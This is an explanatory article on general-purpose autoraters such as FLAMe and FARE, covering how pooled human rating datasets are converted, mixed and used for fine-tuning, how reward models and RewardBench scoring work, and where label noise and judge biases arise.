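# General-purpose autoraters trained on pooled human judgments: transfer to new rating tasks and use as reward models

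## What an autorater is and why people train one on human ratings

An autorater is a language model that judges the quality of text, usually the output of another language model. The judgment may be a grade from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. Many researchers call an autorater a "judge". Developers use autoraters to compare models and to train a model to produce more of the outputs that the autorater rates highly.

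People use models as raters because human evaluation is expensive. To grade a long answer, a person has to read it and often check it against a source. *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) cites the cost of large human evaluations as one limit, and adds that human ratings are subjective and vary from rater to rater. Some material is also too hard for the people who usually do this work. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that crowdworkers under time pressure make mistakes on proofs and code, and may favor whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. Such a bias would also matter for autoraters, since many of them learn from these kinds of ratings.

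### From word overlap to a general judge

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarization, measure how much the wording of an output overlaps with a reference text that a person wrote. If the reference is "the council will sell the statue," the output "local authorities plan to dispose of a sculpture" scores close to zero, although the meaning is nearly the same, while "the council will not sell the statue" scores very well. There is also no single reference for a poem or a piece of advice.

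Researchers then began to fine-tune pretrained language models on human ratings, producing a separate metric for each task, such as translation, summarization, or question answering. These metrics could judge more than the wording, but a team with a new kind of text had to collect new ratings and train a new metric.

Once models such as GPT-4 were available, people could use them to evaluate text without first collecting human ratings. The user puts the criteria and the text into a prompt, and the model returns a verdict. A prompted judge can take on any task that a prompt can describe, which is a big advantage, but its verdicts are also affected by things unrelated to quality. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found prompted judges were influenced by an answer's position, its length and whether the judge had written it. A test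 item in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) illustrates the position problem. It asks for two rhymes for "Moon," and the answer "Soon, Loon" appears as Response A in one version and as Response B in the other. Nothing else changes, so a sound judge should rate that answer the same both times.

A judge's answers can also change with the wording of the request. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items, compares how often a judge's two answers agree when a request is reworded and when it is repeated word for word. Across twenty-five judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task whose answers lie on an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the other three.

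An obvious remedy is to train a model specifically to judge, but this requires judgments to train on. Several early judge models were trained on GPT-4's outputs. Vu and colleagues avoided this because a model trained on another model's judgments may pick up its biases and errors, and because the terms of some proprietary services forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. Collecting new human ratings was too expensive, but years of published studies had already produced many rating datasets, each with its own format and criteria. Converted to one format, these datasets form a judgment pool, and one model fine-tuned on the whole pool might serve as a judge for many purposes.

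Vu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and UMass Amherst built a family of autoraters called FLAMe (Foundational Large Autorater Models). They fine-tuned PaLM-2-24B, a Google model with 24 billion parameters, on 5.3 million human judgments from 102 rating tasks. They expected the size and variety of this data to teach the models general patterns of human judgment and to limit the effect of noisy ratings.

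FARE (Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators) is a later family of autoraters from Salesforce AI Research. Xu and colleagues trained models of 8 and 20 billion parameters on 2.5 million samples, with an emphasis on reasoning. Humans supplied only some of the labels, and many came from strong language models or automatic checks against known answers.

### Multitask instruction tuning

Why should practice on 102 rating tasks help with the 103rd? The expectation comes from earlier work on ordinary language tasks.

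*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, a model that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. For translation, the input is "translate English to German: That is good." and the target is "Das ist gut." For classification, the target is the label written as a word, such as "entailment" when one sentence implies another. This format lets one model learn all of the tasks together with one training objective. Rating can use the same format. For example, the input can be instructions, an article and a summary, and the output is "No" if the summary contains something the article does not support.

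In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used this kind of format to test whether training carries over to new tasks. They rewrote 62 datasets as natural-language instructions, with ten templates for each dataset, and sorted them into twelve clusters by task type. Then they fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on all the clusters except the one under test. This procedure is called instruction tuning, and they named the resulting model FLAN. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Average performance on held-out clusters rose as they added training clusters, and it had not leveled off at seven, the most they tried.

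*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson et al., 2021) describes a similar experiment on a much smaller model. The model, T0, has 11 billion parameters, about one-sixteenth as many as GPT-3. Its training data included no datasets from four types of task, but it matched or exceeded GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from those types. *The Flan Collection* (2023) later merged the most popular public pools of this kind. Models trained on the merged pool did better than models trained on the earlier pools, both on tasks in the training set and on tasks outside it.

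FLAMe applies the same idea to judging. Its hypothesis is that training a model on a variety of rating tasks should make it able to do new ones. FLAMe also builds directly on instruction tuning, since Vu and colleagues started with a PaLM-2-24B model that had already been tuned on the Flan collection and then trained it on ratings.

The earlier results came with conditions. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where instructions add little. When they removed the instructions from training but kept the tasks, performance on held-out clusters dropped substantially, so varied examples alone were not enough. In their models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning made held-out performance worse. They suggested that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. T0, which has a different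 architecture, gained at 11 billion parameters, so there is probably no single size below which the method fails.

The analogy to FLAN is also imperfect because FLAN's task clusters ranged from translation to sentiment analysis, while a pool of human judgments contains little besides rating tasks. Transfer between two rating tasks should be easier than transfer from translation to logic, but the 2021 experiments did not test this.

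### Four kinds of rating

Vu and colleagues sort rating tasks by what the model receives and what it must return.

| Kind of rating | What the model judges | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Two responses to the same request | Which response is more helpful? | A or B |
| Pointwise | One response, on one attribute | How coherent is this, from 1 to 5? | A number |
| Classification | One response, against fixed categories | Did the response follow the instructions? | Yes or no |
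| Open-ended | One or more responses | Why is response A better than response B? | Free text |

A rating task here is one assignment with its own instructions and criteria. A single dataset can yield several tasks, so 102 tasks does not mean 102 datasets. HelpSteer, for example, yields five because people graded its model responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

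Xu and colleagues group evaluation tasks a little differently for FARE. They keep pairwise comparison and single ratings, and add finding errors in individual steps of a solution and verification, in which the judge decides whether an answer is correct, with or without a reference answer. In their notation, the judge maps an input (p, q, R) to an output (c, j), where p is the protocol (the task and its criteria), q is the original question, R is the set of responses, c is a written critique, and j is the final judgment. The user can tell the judge to leave out the critique and return only j, which is faster.

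### Reward models, scores and verdicts

A reward model is a model whose judgments are used to train another model or to select among its outputs. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see a prompt with two or more responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. They rely on human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better.

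The classic reward model outputs a single number, r, for each response. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction: take a language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a number, and fit it to the human choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

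Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give about 0.73, and a single score has no meaning by itself under this formula.

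Training minimizes the penalty log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), averaged over the human choices. In the example, if the person chose A, the penalty is log(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is about 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's until B eventually scores higher.

FLAMe and FARE instead write a verdict in words, and for a pairwise task they read both responses together. A model that compares pairs can change its verdict when the order of the responses changes, and it can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scoring each response separately avoids both problems. The advantage of a written verdict is flexibility. Vu and colleagues point out that ordinary reward models learn mainly from pairwise data and aim at overall preference, whereas a user can prompt FLAMe to judge one aspect, such as safety.

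The two types overlap. Tan and colleagues note that this kind of judge can act as a generative reward model, since its preferences can also be used for RLHF. The judge can also produce a number. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* restricts the judge to a one-token answer, A or B, and takes the probability that the model assigns to each.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

Researchers nearly always claim that a general-purpose autorater did well on something it had not seen, which can refer to any of three rather different tests.

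The mildest test uses new examples but keeps the dataset and instructions from training. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes between test pairs with new responses to a training question and pairs in which the question is also new.

A new dataset is a harder test because other people collected the ratings, perhaps with other guidelines and on outputs from other models. The task may still be one the autorater was trained on, such as choosing the more helpful of two responses.

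A new kind of task is the hardest case. Wei and colleagues used this standard for FLAN, counting a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from its task cluster. They also dropped paraphrase detection from training when they tested the model on judging whether one sentence implies another, because the two clusters are similar. Deciding which tasks are of the same kind is still a matter of judgment, and Sanh and colleagues concede that the grouping of language tasks is fuzzy.

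Under the FLAN standard, training on one pairwise preference dataset would arguably make every pairwise preference benchmark a seen task. Vu and colleagues use a looser rule, which counts two tasks with similar criteria as distinct if they come from different datasets. Their held-out tasks, which are kept out of training and used only for testing, may therefore be familiar tasks on new datasets. They can also be new tasks on datasets used in training. For one benchmark of summaries, Vu and colleagues trained on the pairwise ratings and tested on the pointwise ones.

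### How RewardBench and consistent accuracy work

RewardBench is the benchmark on which FLAMe's headline comparison rests. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and the model under test earns a point when it prefers the better one. Guessing gives 50%. The pairs fall into four categories:

- Chat (358 pairs) pits clearly good answers to everyday requests against weaker ones.
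- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and polished responses that answer a slightly different request.
- Safety (740) rewards refusal of dangerous requests, and also rewards an answer to harmless requests that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code against buggy code and correct mathematics against faulty solutions.

Within a category, every pair counts equally, except in Reasoning, where mathematics and code each make up half the score although there are more than twice as many code pairs. The overall score is the average of the category scores, so one Chat pair counts about four times as much as an average Reasoning pair.

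The original scoring had a fifth part, Prior Sets, which was drawn from older preference datasets and counted at half weight. Vu and colleagues left it out because FLAMe had trained on three of its four datasets. This changes the totals slightly, so two papers can differ by half a point on the same model only because they average its scores differently. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 97.6 on Chat, 58.9 on Chat Hard, 69.2 on Safety and 78.5 on Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues include its 70.4 on Prior Sets and report an overall score of 75.4, while Vu and colleagues report the plain mean of the four categories, 76.0.

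RewardBench has also become easier over time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor built from new human-written prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

When a judge reads both responses together, it can pick the better one just because of the order they appear in, and plain accuracy still counts that verdict as correct. Consistent accuracy addresses this by showing the judge every pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time, and giving credit only if it picks the better response both times. Tan and colleagues scored JudgeBench this way, except that if a judge may declare ties, a correct choice in one order and a tie in the other still counts as correct.

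A judge that flips a coin is right in both orders 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), which is the baseline for consistent accuracy. A judge that always picks the first response gets about 50% on plain accuracy when pairs are randomly ordered, and 0% on consistent accuracy. A judge that is right 80% of the time in each order can score from 60% to 80% on consistent accuracy, depending on how many of its errors fall on the same pairs.

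A judge can score below the 25% expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues report that Atla Selene, a trained 8-billion-parameter judge, scores 12.41% on ReasoningJudgeBench, a test of reasoning judgments. The most likely explanation is that it strongly favors one position, though a judge that reliably chooses the wrong answer could also score this low. Consistent accuracy also can't be compared directly with RewardBench scores, because their guessing baselines differ. A score of 60% is 10 points above guessing on RewardBench but 35 points above guessing in consistent accuracy.

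## Turning a hundred rating datasets into one training set

Vu and colleagues drew FLAMe's 102 tasks from published studies that weren't designed to be combined. They list 55 sources. In one, people judged whether a news summary contained invented facts. In another they chose the better of two chatbot answers, and in a third they marked errors in GPT-3-generated text. Many of the studies had little documentation, so someone had to work out what their labels meant before training a model on them.

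### Which datasets qualified

Vu and colleagues used only public datasets with permissive licenses so that others could inspect and repeat their work. They took the data from Hugging Face Datasets, TensorFlow Datasets, or the original researchers' GitHub pages. But using only public data excludes the preference data that AI companies collect for their own models and keep private.

The labels also had to come from people, but the text they judged could be, and often was, written by a language model.

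Vu and colleagues also looked for datasets that together covered all four kinds of rating and a wide range of abilities, including factual accuracy, safety, reasoning, coding and creative writing.

### From a published dataset to a set of tasks

For each dataset, Vu and colleagues read the original study and asked its researchers about anything ambiguous. They then downloaded the files and picked out the fields that contained human assessments. They wrote a task definition and instructions by hand, following the original raters' instructions where these were available. Finally, they converted every example to the same text format.

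The reading and the letters matter because a column of numbers is hard to interpret by itself. If a file of summary ratings has a field called "label" that contains zeros and ones, a zero might mean that the summary has no errors or that it failed the check. A team that guesses wrong will train its model on thousands of reversed judgments and won't be able to detect the mistake from the file alone.

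All this typically took three to four hours per dataset. For 55 sources, that is 165 to 220 hours, or about a month of one person's working time. Collecting the 5.3 million ratings from scratch, at one minute each, would take about 88,000 hours, or more than forty years of full-time work.

It helps to split a dataset like HelpSteer, which rates responses on five attributes, into a separate task for each attribute. An accurate but rambling answer to a tax question might score high on both correctness and verbosity, though high verbosity is usually not a strength. A single "quality" task would have to combine these scores into one number. With separate tasks, the same answer can appear in training with five different questions and five different targets.

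Grades can also be turned into comparisons. If two answers to the same prompt have different helpfulness grades, the one with the higher grade wins. Vu and colleagues list HelpSteer as a source of both pairwise and pointwise tasks.

### What the model sees

Every training example has three blocks of text. The INSTRUCTIONS block contains a title, a description of the task and the names of the fields the answer must fill in. The CONTEXT block contains the material to judge, with a label in front of each piece. The EVALUATION block contains the human judgment. The model receives the first two blocks as input and learns to write the third.

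Vu and colleagues illustrate the format with a news story about a sculpture by Henry Moore. The instructions are to judge whether a summary is fully attributable to its source article, meaning that the article supports everything in the summary. The model must answer yes or no and explain why.

The article appears under CONTEXT. Tower Hamlets Council, in London, plans to sell Moore's *Draped Seated Woman* because of budget cuts. The council says the risk of theft and vandalism has made the work too expensive to insure on public display. The article also covers the sculpture's history, from its purchase for £6,000 in 1960 to its move to a sculpture park in Yorkshire in 1997. A one-sentence summary below the article states that a Moore sculpture of a woman sitting on a concrete plinth is to be sold.

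The target under EVALUATION is "No", with the explanation that the article never mentions a concrete plinth.

This is a good example because the summary is mostly right. The sculpture is by Moore, it shows a seated woman, and the council does want to sell it. Even the plinth might exist. But the task is to judge whether the article supports the summary, so one unsupported detail is enough for a "No". If the question were "Is this a good summary?", many people would probably give it a high grade. The same article and summary could therefore appear under another task with the opposite verdict, and the model needs the instructions to determine which verdict to give.

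Adding a task in this format requires only new instructions and labels for its fields. At test time, a user describes an unfamiliar task in the same layout and leaves the last block for the model to fill.

### What is in the pool

In the conference version of their paper, Vu and colleagues break the 5.3 million data points down by kind of rating. Pairwise comparisons make up 38.8%, classification 34.9%, pointwise ratings 13.3% and open-ended evaluation 13.0%. They also sort the data by the ability under judgment:

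| Ability | Share of data | Some of the sources | What the target records |
|---|---|---|---|
| General response quality | 40.7% | Summary Comparisons, Chatbot Arena conversations, WebGPT, HelpSteer | A preference, or a grade for something like fluency or helpfulness |
| Factuality | 29.3% | XSum Hallucination, FRANK, VitaminC, MNLI | Mostly, whether one text supports another |
| Safety | 10.3% | HH RLHF Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Which response is less harmful, or whether one is harmful |
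| Coding | 9.8% | Code Contests, CommitPack, COFFEE | Which of two programs is correct |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7% | LIMA, TULU-2 | A good response, with no rating |
| Mathematics | 3.2% | PRM800K | Which of two solutions is correct |

The two breakdowns are correlated. All the coding and mathematics sources in the list are pairwise, while the twenty factuality sources all use categories, scores or explanations instead. So FLAMe was trained to choose the better of two programs and to check a single claim against a document, but its rating data included no examples of grading one program alone or deciding which of two summaries is more faithful. A test on new tasks should measure, among other things, whether a model can recombine what it has learned to handle such cases.

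The data is also mainly in English, and FLAMe's training examples were limited to 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words), including the instructions. Checking a summary of a whole book would require far more text than that. Vu and colleagues warn that the models might do poorly on other languages and on long documents.

### How many of the 5.3 million are human judgments of quality?

The usual description of the collection is "5M+ human judgments". That is a generous way to count.

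The clearest exception is the instruction-tuning data, about 355,000 examples (6.7% of 5.3 million) that contain no judgments. The model sees a request and learns to produce a human-written response or the correct solution to a mathematics problem. Vu and colleagues included these examples so that the model would not lose its general ability to follow instructions while it learned to rate. They took only the parts of TULU-2, a larger instruction-tuning collection, that have human-written responses.

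The coding data, at roughly 520,000 examples, is a less obvious case of human judgment. Vu and colleagues paired correct programs with buggy ones, and the target is the correct program. People wrote much of this code, but no rater had to compare the two programs. This is partly an advantage, because whether a program works doesn't depend on how confident or tidy its author sounds. But the model learns correctness from these pairs, not human taste. Together, coding and instruction tuning account for about one data point in six.

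Some of the factuality data consists of human judgments that were not about quality. MNLI, for example, is a dataset for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given "The council sold the statue to a museum," the sentence "The council no longer owns the statue" follows, and "The museum paid in cash" doesn't. Vu and colleagues argue that this is close to attribution, since a summary is attributable to an article if its claims follow from the article. That seems reasonable. The link is weaker for a few other sources, such as STS-B (human scores of how similar two sentences are in meaning) and QQP (pairs of questions from Quora), because two sentences can be very similar even if both are bad.

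SHP takes its preferences from votes on Reddit comments. The voters had no instructions or shared criterion, so some reward a useful answer and others a joke. Vu and colleagues had no original rating guidelines to follow when they wrote instructions for this kind of task, so their definition describes what the votes probably mean.

Much of this data probably still helps in training a judge, and the correct-versus-buggy pairs may be cleaner than anything a crowdworker could supply. But the 5.3 million training examples are of several kinds, and not all of them record a person grading a piece of text.

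### What pooling does to noisy ratings

Vu and colleagues hoped that a large and varied pool would limit the harm from poor ratings, but they did not test this. They deliberately left the effects of data size and quality out of their analysis, since earlier work on multitask learning had studied them, and they do not report how often raters in the source datasets agreed with one another. The case for pooling therefore has to rest on reasoning about what kinds of error a large dataset can absorb.

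Careless mistakes are the easiest kind of rating error to handle because they tend to average out. Suppose raters pick the worse of two answers 20% of the time, at random. A model that saw one comparison would learn the wrong preference 20% of the time. If it saw five comparable pairs and followed the majority, it would be wrong only when at least three labels were wrong, which happens about 6% of the time. With twenty-five pairs, it would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Real training is more complicated than a vote because no two pairs are quite alike and the model has to recognize what they have in common. But this averaging is why a model can end up more accurate than the people who labeled its data.

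Under the same assumption, two such raters agree 68% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Even a perfect judge would match only 80% of the labels from one of them. An autorater that scores 75% on a benchmark with labels like these is therefore close to a perfect judge's score, and a score of 90% would be suspicious.

More data doesn't correct errors that raters share. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one on a certain kind of question. With five examples, the majority might favor the correct answer by chance, but with five thousand it almost certainly won't, and the model will learn the preference for the long answer more reliably than it would from a small dataset. Vu and colleagues warn more generally that their models can inherit and amplify biases in human evaluations, including biases about race and gender. Pooling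 varied datasets might offer some protection, since programs labeled as working or broken aren't rated higher just for being long. But that depends on whether what the model learns from code transfers to prose.

Scale does seem to help with a related fault, inconsistency. Xu and colleagues showed their FARE judges the same two responses in both orders and found that the verdicts became steadily more consistent during training. The 8-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict both times in about 82% of cases on average, against 73% for its starting model. However, a perfectly consistent judge can still repeat a bias that all its raters had.

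### Conflicting criteria and different scales

Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. HH RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. If someone asks how to pick a lock, a detailed answer might win on helpfulness and a refusal on harmlessness. If a team pooled the two sets without instructions specifying the criterion, the model would get contradictory targets for the same input and could at best predict some average of the two.

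Putting a task definition before each example removes the contradiction because the inputs now differ. The model can learn to give one verdict for "Which response is more helpful?" and the other for "Which response is less harmful?" Much of the value of the hand-written instructions probably comes from resolving such conflicts.

Instructions can only distinguish tasks by differences that someone wrote down, though. Two teams might both ask raters which answer is "better", but one might train its raters to penalize any factual error and the other to imagine a typical user. If those guidelines are lost, the two task definitions will look nearly identical, and the disagreement between the teams' ratings will add noise to the training data.

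Scales raise a similar problem. The text format lets each dataset keep its own scale, since the instructions can specify a range such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, and the target is the score written as text. Vu and colleagues don't describe converting scores to a common range. Keeping the original scales avoids some arbitrary arithmetic but doesn't correct for differences in strictness. If raters in one study gave a 4 to any decent answer and raters in another reserved it for excellent ones, the model may learn each standard as a property of its task. On a new task, it has no basis for applying one standard over the other.

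This problem affects comparisons much less. A strict rater might give two answers a 2 and a 3, and a lenient one might give them a 4 and a 5, but both put the second answer first. A pool of pairwise data can therefore combine judgments from raters who would disagree about almost every individual score. A judge trained on such a pool should rank answers on a new task more reliably than it assigns exact grades.

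### Human labels or labels from a model?

A strong language model could write new ratings as an alternative to gathering old human ones. Vu and colleagues grant that these would be more consistent, because using one model and one prompt avoids fifty-five different interpretations of a score of 4. They still rejected this approach because of inherited errors and the terms of use of proprietary models, as the previous section explained.

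Errors inherited from GPT-4 are a concern because many labels share them. When GPT-4 favors a certain kind of answer, that bias affects every label for such answers in the dataset, whereas two crowdworkers who misread questions will probably misread different ones. Human raters have common biases too, so the difference is one of degree, but a pool of ratings from dozens of research teams at least combines more than one set of biases.

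It is unclear whether human labels produce a better judge than labels from a model. Vu and colleagues point out that FLAMe far outperforms Prometheus-2, an open judge trained on model-written judgments. On RewardBench, FLAMe scored 86.0 and the larger version of Prometheus-2 scored 75.3. But this gap is weak evidence about the labels, because the two models differ in many other ways, including their starting models and the amount and variety of their training data. The comparison with FARE doesn't settle the question either, because that project changed the starting models, the tasks and the training method as well as the source of the labels. A fair test would train one model twice on the same examples, once with human labels and once with labels from a model, but Vu and colleagues did not run this experiment.

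### FARE's mixed data

Xu and colleagues were less strict about where labels came from. Of FARE's 2.5 million samples, 1.4 million come from existing datasets annotated by humans or by leading language models. FLAMe also used three of the sources: HelpSteer, BeaverTails and the harmlessness part of HH RLHF. But Xu and colleagues mostly looked for datasets from 2024 or later, such as HelpSteer3, a 2025 collection of human annotations, because these contain responses from more recent models.

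They also reused preference pairs that developers had prepared for training chatbots. Each pair already has a preferred and a rejected response, so turning it into a pairwise rating task takes little effort. In a field with definite answers, like mathematics, each response can also become a separate verification task. As with FLAMe, the team wrote a rubric for every source and followed the original annotation instructions where there were any.

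Xu and colleagues found that the resulting dataset had too little verification data, that its comparisons were mostly about chat, and that it lacked the difficult problems developers now use to train reasoning models. Archives of old human ratings were unlikely to fill these gaps, so the researchers made the remaining 1.1 million samples themselves, in two ways.

The simpler way is to take a correct example and introduce an error. Language models can call external tools by writing a short structured command, such as a request for a weather forecast with a city and a number of days. A program can take a correct command and delete the city, add an argument that the tool doesn't accept, replace the number 3 with the word "three" or damage the punctuation. The correct and damaged versions form a pair, and the correct one is clearly better. However, a judge trained this way learns only from errors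 that the team thought of, and a real model may well make others.

For problems with known answers, Xu and colleagues used a procedure they call generate-then-grade. They took questions from existing mathematics and logical reasoning datasets and sampled up to twenty responses to each from a group of twelve models, which included open models from several companies as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They then sorted the responses into correct and incorrect by comparing each with the known answer, without involving a rater. If twelve of twenty responses are correct, the question can yield twenty verification samples and up to 96 different pairs of one correct and one incorrect response.

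GPT-4o's role here differs from the one Vu and colleagues objected to. It wrote the responses for the judge to assess, and the labels came from known answers, so any preferences GPT-4o has as a judge do not enter the data. These labels depend only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out counts as correct. The method also cannot label responses to tasks with no answer to check, such as writing a condolence letter or a poem. FARE's labels for those tasks come from existing datasets, with whatever human or model biases they contain.

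### A filter for bad labels, and its side effects

FARE's training procedure also removes some of the data. A typical label is a verdict without reasoning, but Xu and colleagues wanted a judge that could write a critique before its verdict. So they had the model being trained judge each sample four times, and kept one attempt at random from those whose verdict matched the label. If none matched, they discarded the sample.

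This can filter out some wrong labels. Suppose a label is wrong and the model gives the correct verdict 90% of the time. The sample is dropped only if all four attempts disagree with the label, which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if the attempts are independent. The other third of such samples remain. In the attempts kept for these samples, the model argued for the wrong verdict, and training reinforces both the argument and the verdict.

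The filter also removes good data. If the model judges a hard problem correctly only 30% of the time, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that all four attempts fail and a correct label is discarded. The model has the most to learn from these samples. FLAMe's simpler training uses the human label directly as the target, without this filter, so it keeps both the hard examples and the mislabeled ones.

### Whether other people can use the collection

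In their July 2024 preprint, Vu and colleagues promised to make FLAMe's data public. In the conference version, which appeared that November, they say they are releasing the collection and give the address of a Hugging Face repository.

Google's *flame-collection* (2024) repository contained no data about six months after its first commit on September 23, 2024. That was still its only commit, and it held just a small configuration file and a 30-byte README containing only a license tag.

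Vu and colleagues use open-source data and said they would share it, but their list of contributions doesn't include releasing the trained models. A news article in The Decoder, *Google Deepmind develops open-source AI to tackle biases in evaluating language models*, describes FLAMe itself as open source in its headline.

Another team could rebuild much of the pool, since Vu and colleagues name all the sources and chose public ones. The team would have to download the datasets, decide which fields and subsets to use, and write more than a hundred task definitions. It would also have to ask the original researchers the same questions Vu and colleagues did, because the answers are not in the public files.

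## Training one model on the whole pool

Once the 102 tasks shared a format, Vu and colleagues could train FLAMe on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model gives the target text for each input. Most targets in FLAMe's data are short, such as "B", "4" or "No".

They started from PaLM-2-24B and trained it for 30,000 steps on 256 of Google's TPU chips. At each step, the model processed 32 examples and the Adam optimizer adjusted its weights. The learning rate, which controls the size of these adjustments, was 0.0001.

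FLAMe trained for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 960,000 examples in total. These came from a pool of 5.3 million judgments, so FLAMe was trained on at most 18% of the pool, and probably less, since some examples may have been repeated. Another version of the model trained for 5,000 steps of 8 examples each, or 40,000 in total. Vu and colleagues describe this as about 25 times fewer than FLAMe used, which supports the count of 960,000.

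### How much of each task the model sees

With room for less than a fifth of the data, the team needed a rule for choosing examples. They used examples-proportional mixing, which they took from T5. Each task supplies examples in proportion to its size, but size only counts up to a cap, here 2^16 or 65,536. If task i has n_i examples, its mixture weight (its share of the training examples) is:

w_i = min(n_i, 65,536) / Σ_j min(n_j, 65,536)

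Suppose a pool has only three tasks, with these invented sizes:

| Task | Ratings | Share without a cap | Share with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing poems | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Grading summaries | 50,000 | 2.4% | 42.9% |
| Comparing chat answers | 2,000,000 | 97.5% | 56.2% |

Without the cap, the model would train almost entirely on chat ratings and see few summaries. The cap fixes that, but the poems still get one-fiftieth as many examples as the summaries. Weighting the three tasks equally would give each one 320,000 of the run's 960,000 examples, but the model would then see every poem rating about 320 times and could memorize the ratings.

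In FLAMe's real pool, the capped sizes add up to at most 5.3 million. A task at the cap gets at least 1.2% of the run, or about 12,000 examples, while a task with 1,000 ratings might get as few as 180. That's a problem if the small task most resembles what a user wants to rate. Vu and colleagues came to blame these weights for FLAMe's slow progress on RewardBench. A later section covers their remedy, tail-patch reweighting.

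### What a bare label can teach

SFT minimizes the negative log-probability of the target. For a one-word verdict, this is −log p(verdict). If the label is "A" and the model assigns "A" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. At 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

Even when raters disagree, a model can in principle learn from single labels how likely people are to prefer one option over another, not just which one the majority prefers. If 80% of raters prefer A on pairs of a certain kind, and the model gives A a probability of p, the average loss on those pairs is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8.

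A label doesn't include the rater's reason. If answer A is long and correct, while answer B is short and gets a date wrong, the label "A" fits a preference for accuracy and a preference for length equally well. The model can separate the two only with other examples in which the longer answer loses.

Bare labels also give the model no practice in working through a problem. A model that writes its verdict first has to reach it without writing out any intermediate steps. It may still notice that an article never mentions a concrete plinth, but a wrong sign on the seventh line of a derivation is hard to find this way.

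Some of FLAMe's targets include explanations. In the sculpture example, the answer field comes before the explanation field, so the model generates "No" before it writes any of the explanation. Explanations in this order may teach the model what raters pay attention to, but they can't help it reach a verdict on the example it is judging.

A model trained only on short verdicts may also lose other skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Losing the ability to follow instructions would be serious for a general-purpose judge, because every new rating task comes as written instructions. The pool includes instruction-tuning data to prevent this. PaLM-2-24B could already follow instructions, so the data only has to preserve that skill. Vu and colleagues report no run without this data, so its effect is unknown.

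### FARE's training on its own critiques

FARE can write a critique before its verdict, which lets it reason through the judgment first. Few rating datasets contain critiques to learn from. Xu and colleagues could have had a stronger "teacher" model write them, but they objected that a student trained this way learns from text unlike its own. When the student later judges by itself, it has to continue from its own sentences, which the teacher might never have written.

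They chose rejection-sampling SFT instead, in which the judge supplies its own training text:

1. Take a batch of unused samples, with the same mix of tasks as the whole dataset.
2. Apply the filter from the previous section, which keeps one correct judgment out of four attempts by the current model, if there is one.
3. Delete the critique from a fixed share of the kept judgments, and change their prompts to ask for a verdict alone.
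4. Sort the samples from easy to hard, so that those the model judged correctly four times out of four come first and those it got right only once come last.
5. Fine-tune the model on them in that order, then start again with the next batch.

The update in the last step is:

θ_{t+1} = argmax_θ Σ_{(x,y) ∈ D_t} log π_θ(y | x)

Here D_t is the set of kept samples in round t, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to judgment y given input x. Training starts from the previous weights, θ_t. The objective is the same as FLAMe's, but FLAMe took y from a dataset. In FARE, the model being trained generates y, and only the verdict that y has to match comes from a dataset.

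Xu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model in about 50 rounds of 50,000 samples and the 20-billion-parameter model in about 10 rounds of 250,000. They used bigger batches for the larger model because switching between generating and training takes time. Either way, 2.5 million samples with four judgments each required ten million judgments.

The filter checks only the verdict, so a critique with bad reasoning passes if its verdict is correct. In a pairwise task, a model that guesses has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries (1 − 0.5⁴), and training then reinforces whatever argument came with the lucky guess. If the judge has to name the first wrong step in a ten-step solution, that chance falls to about 34%.

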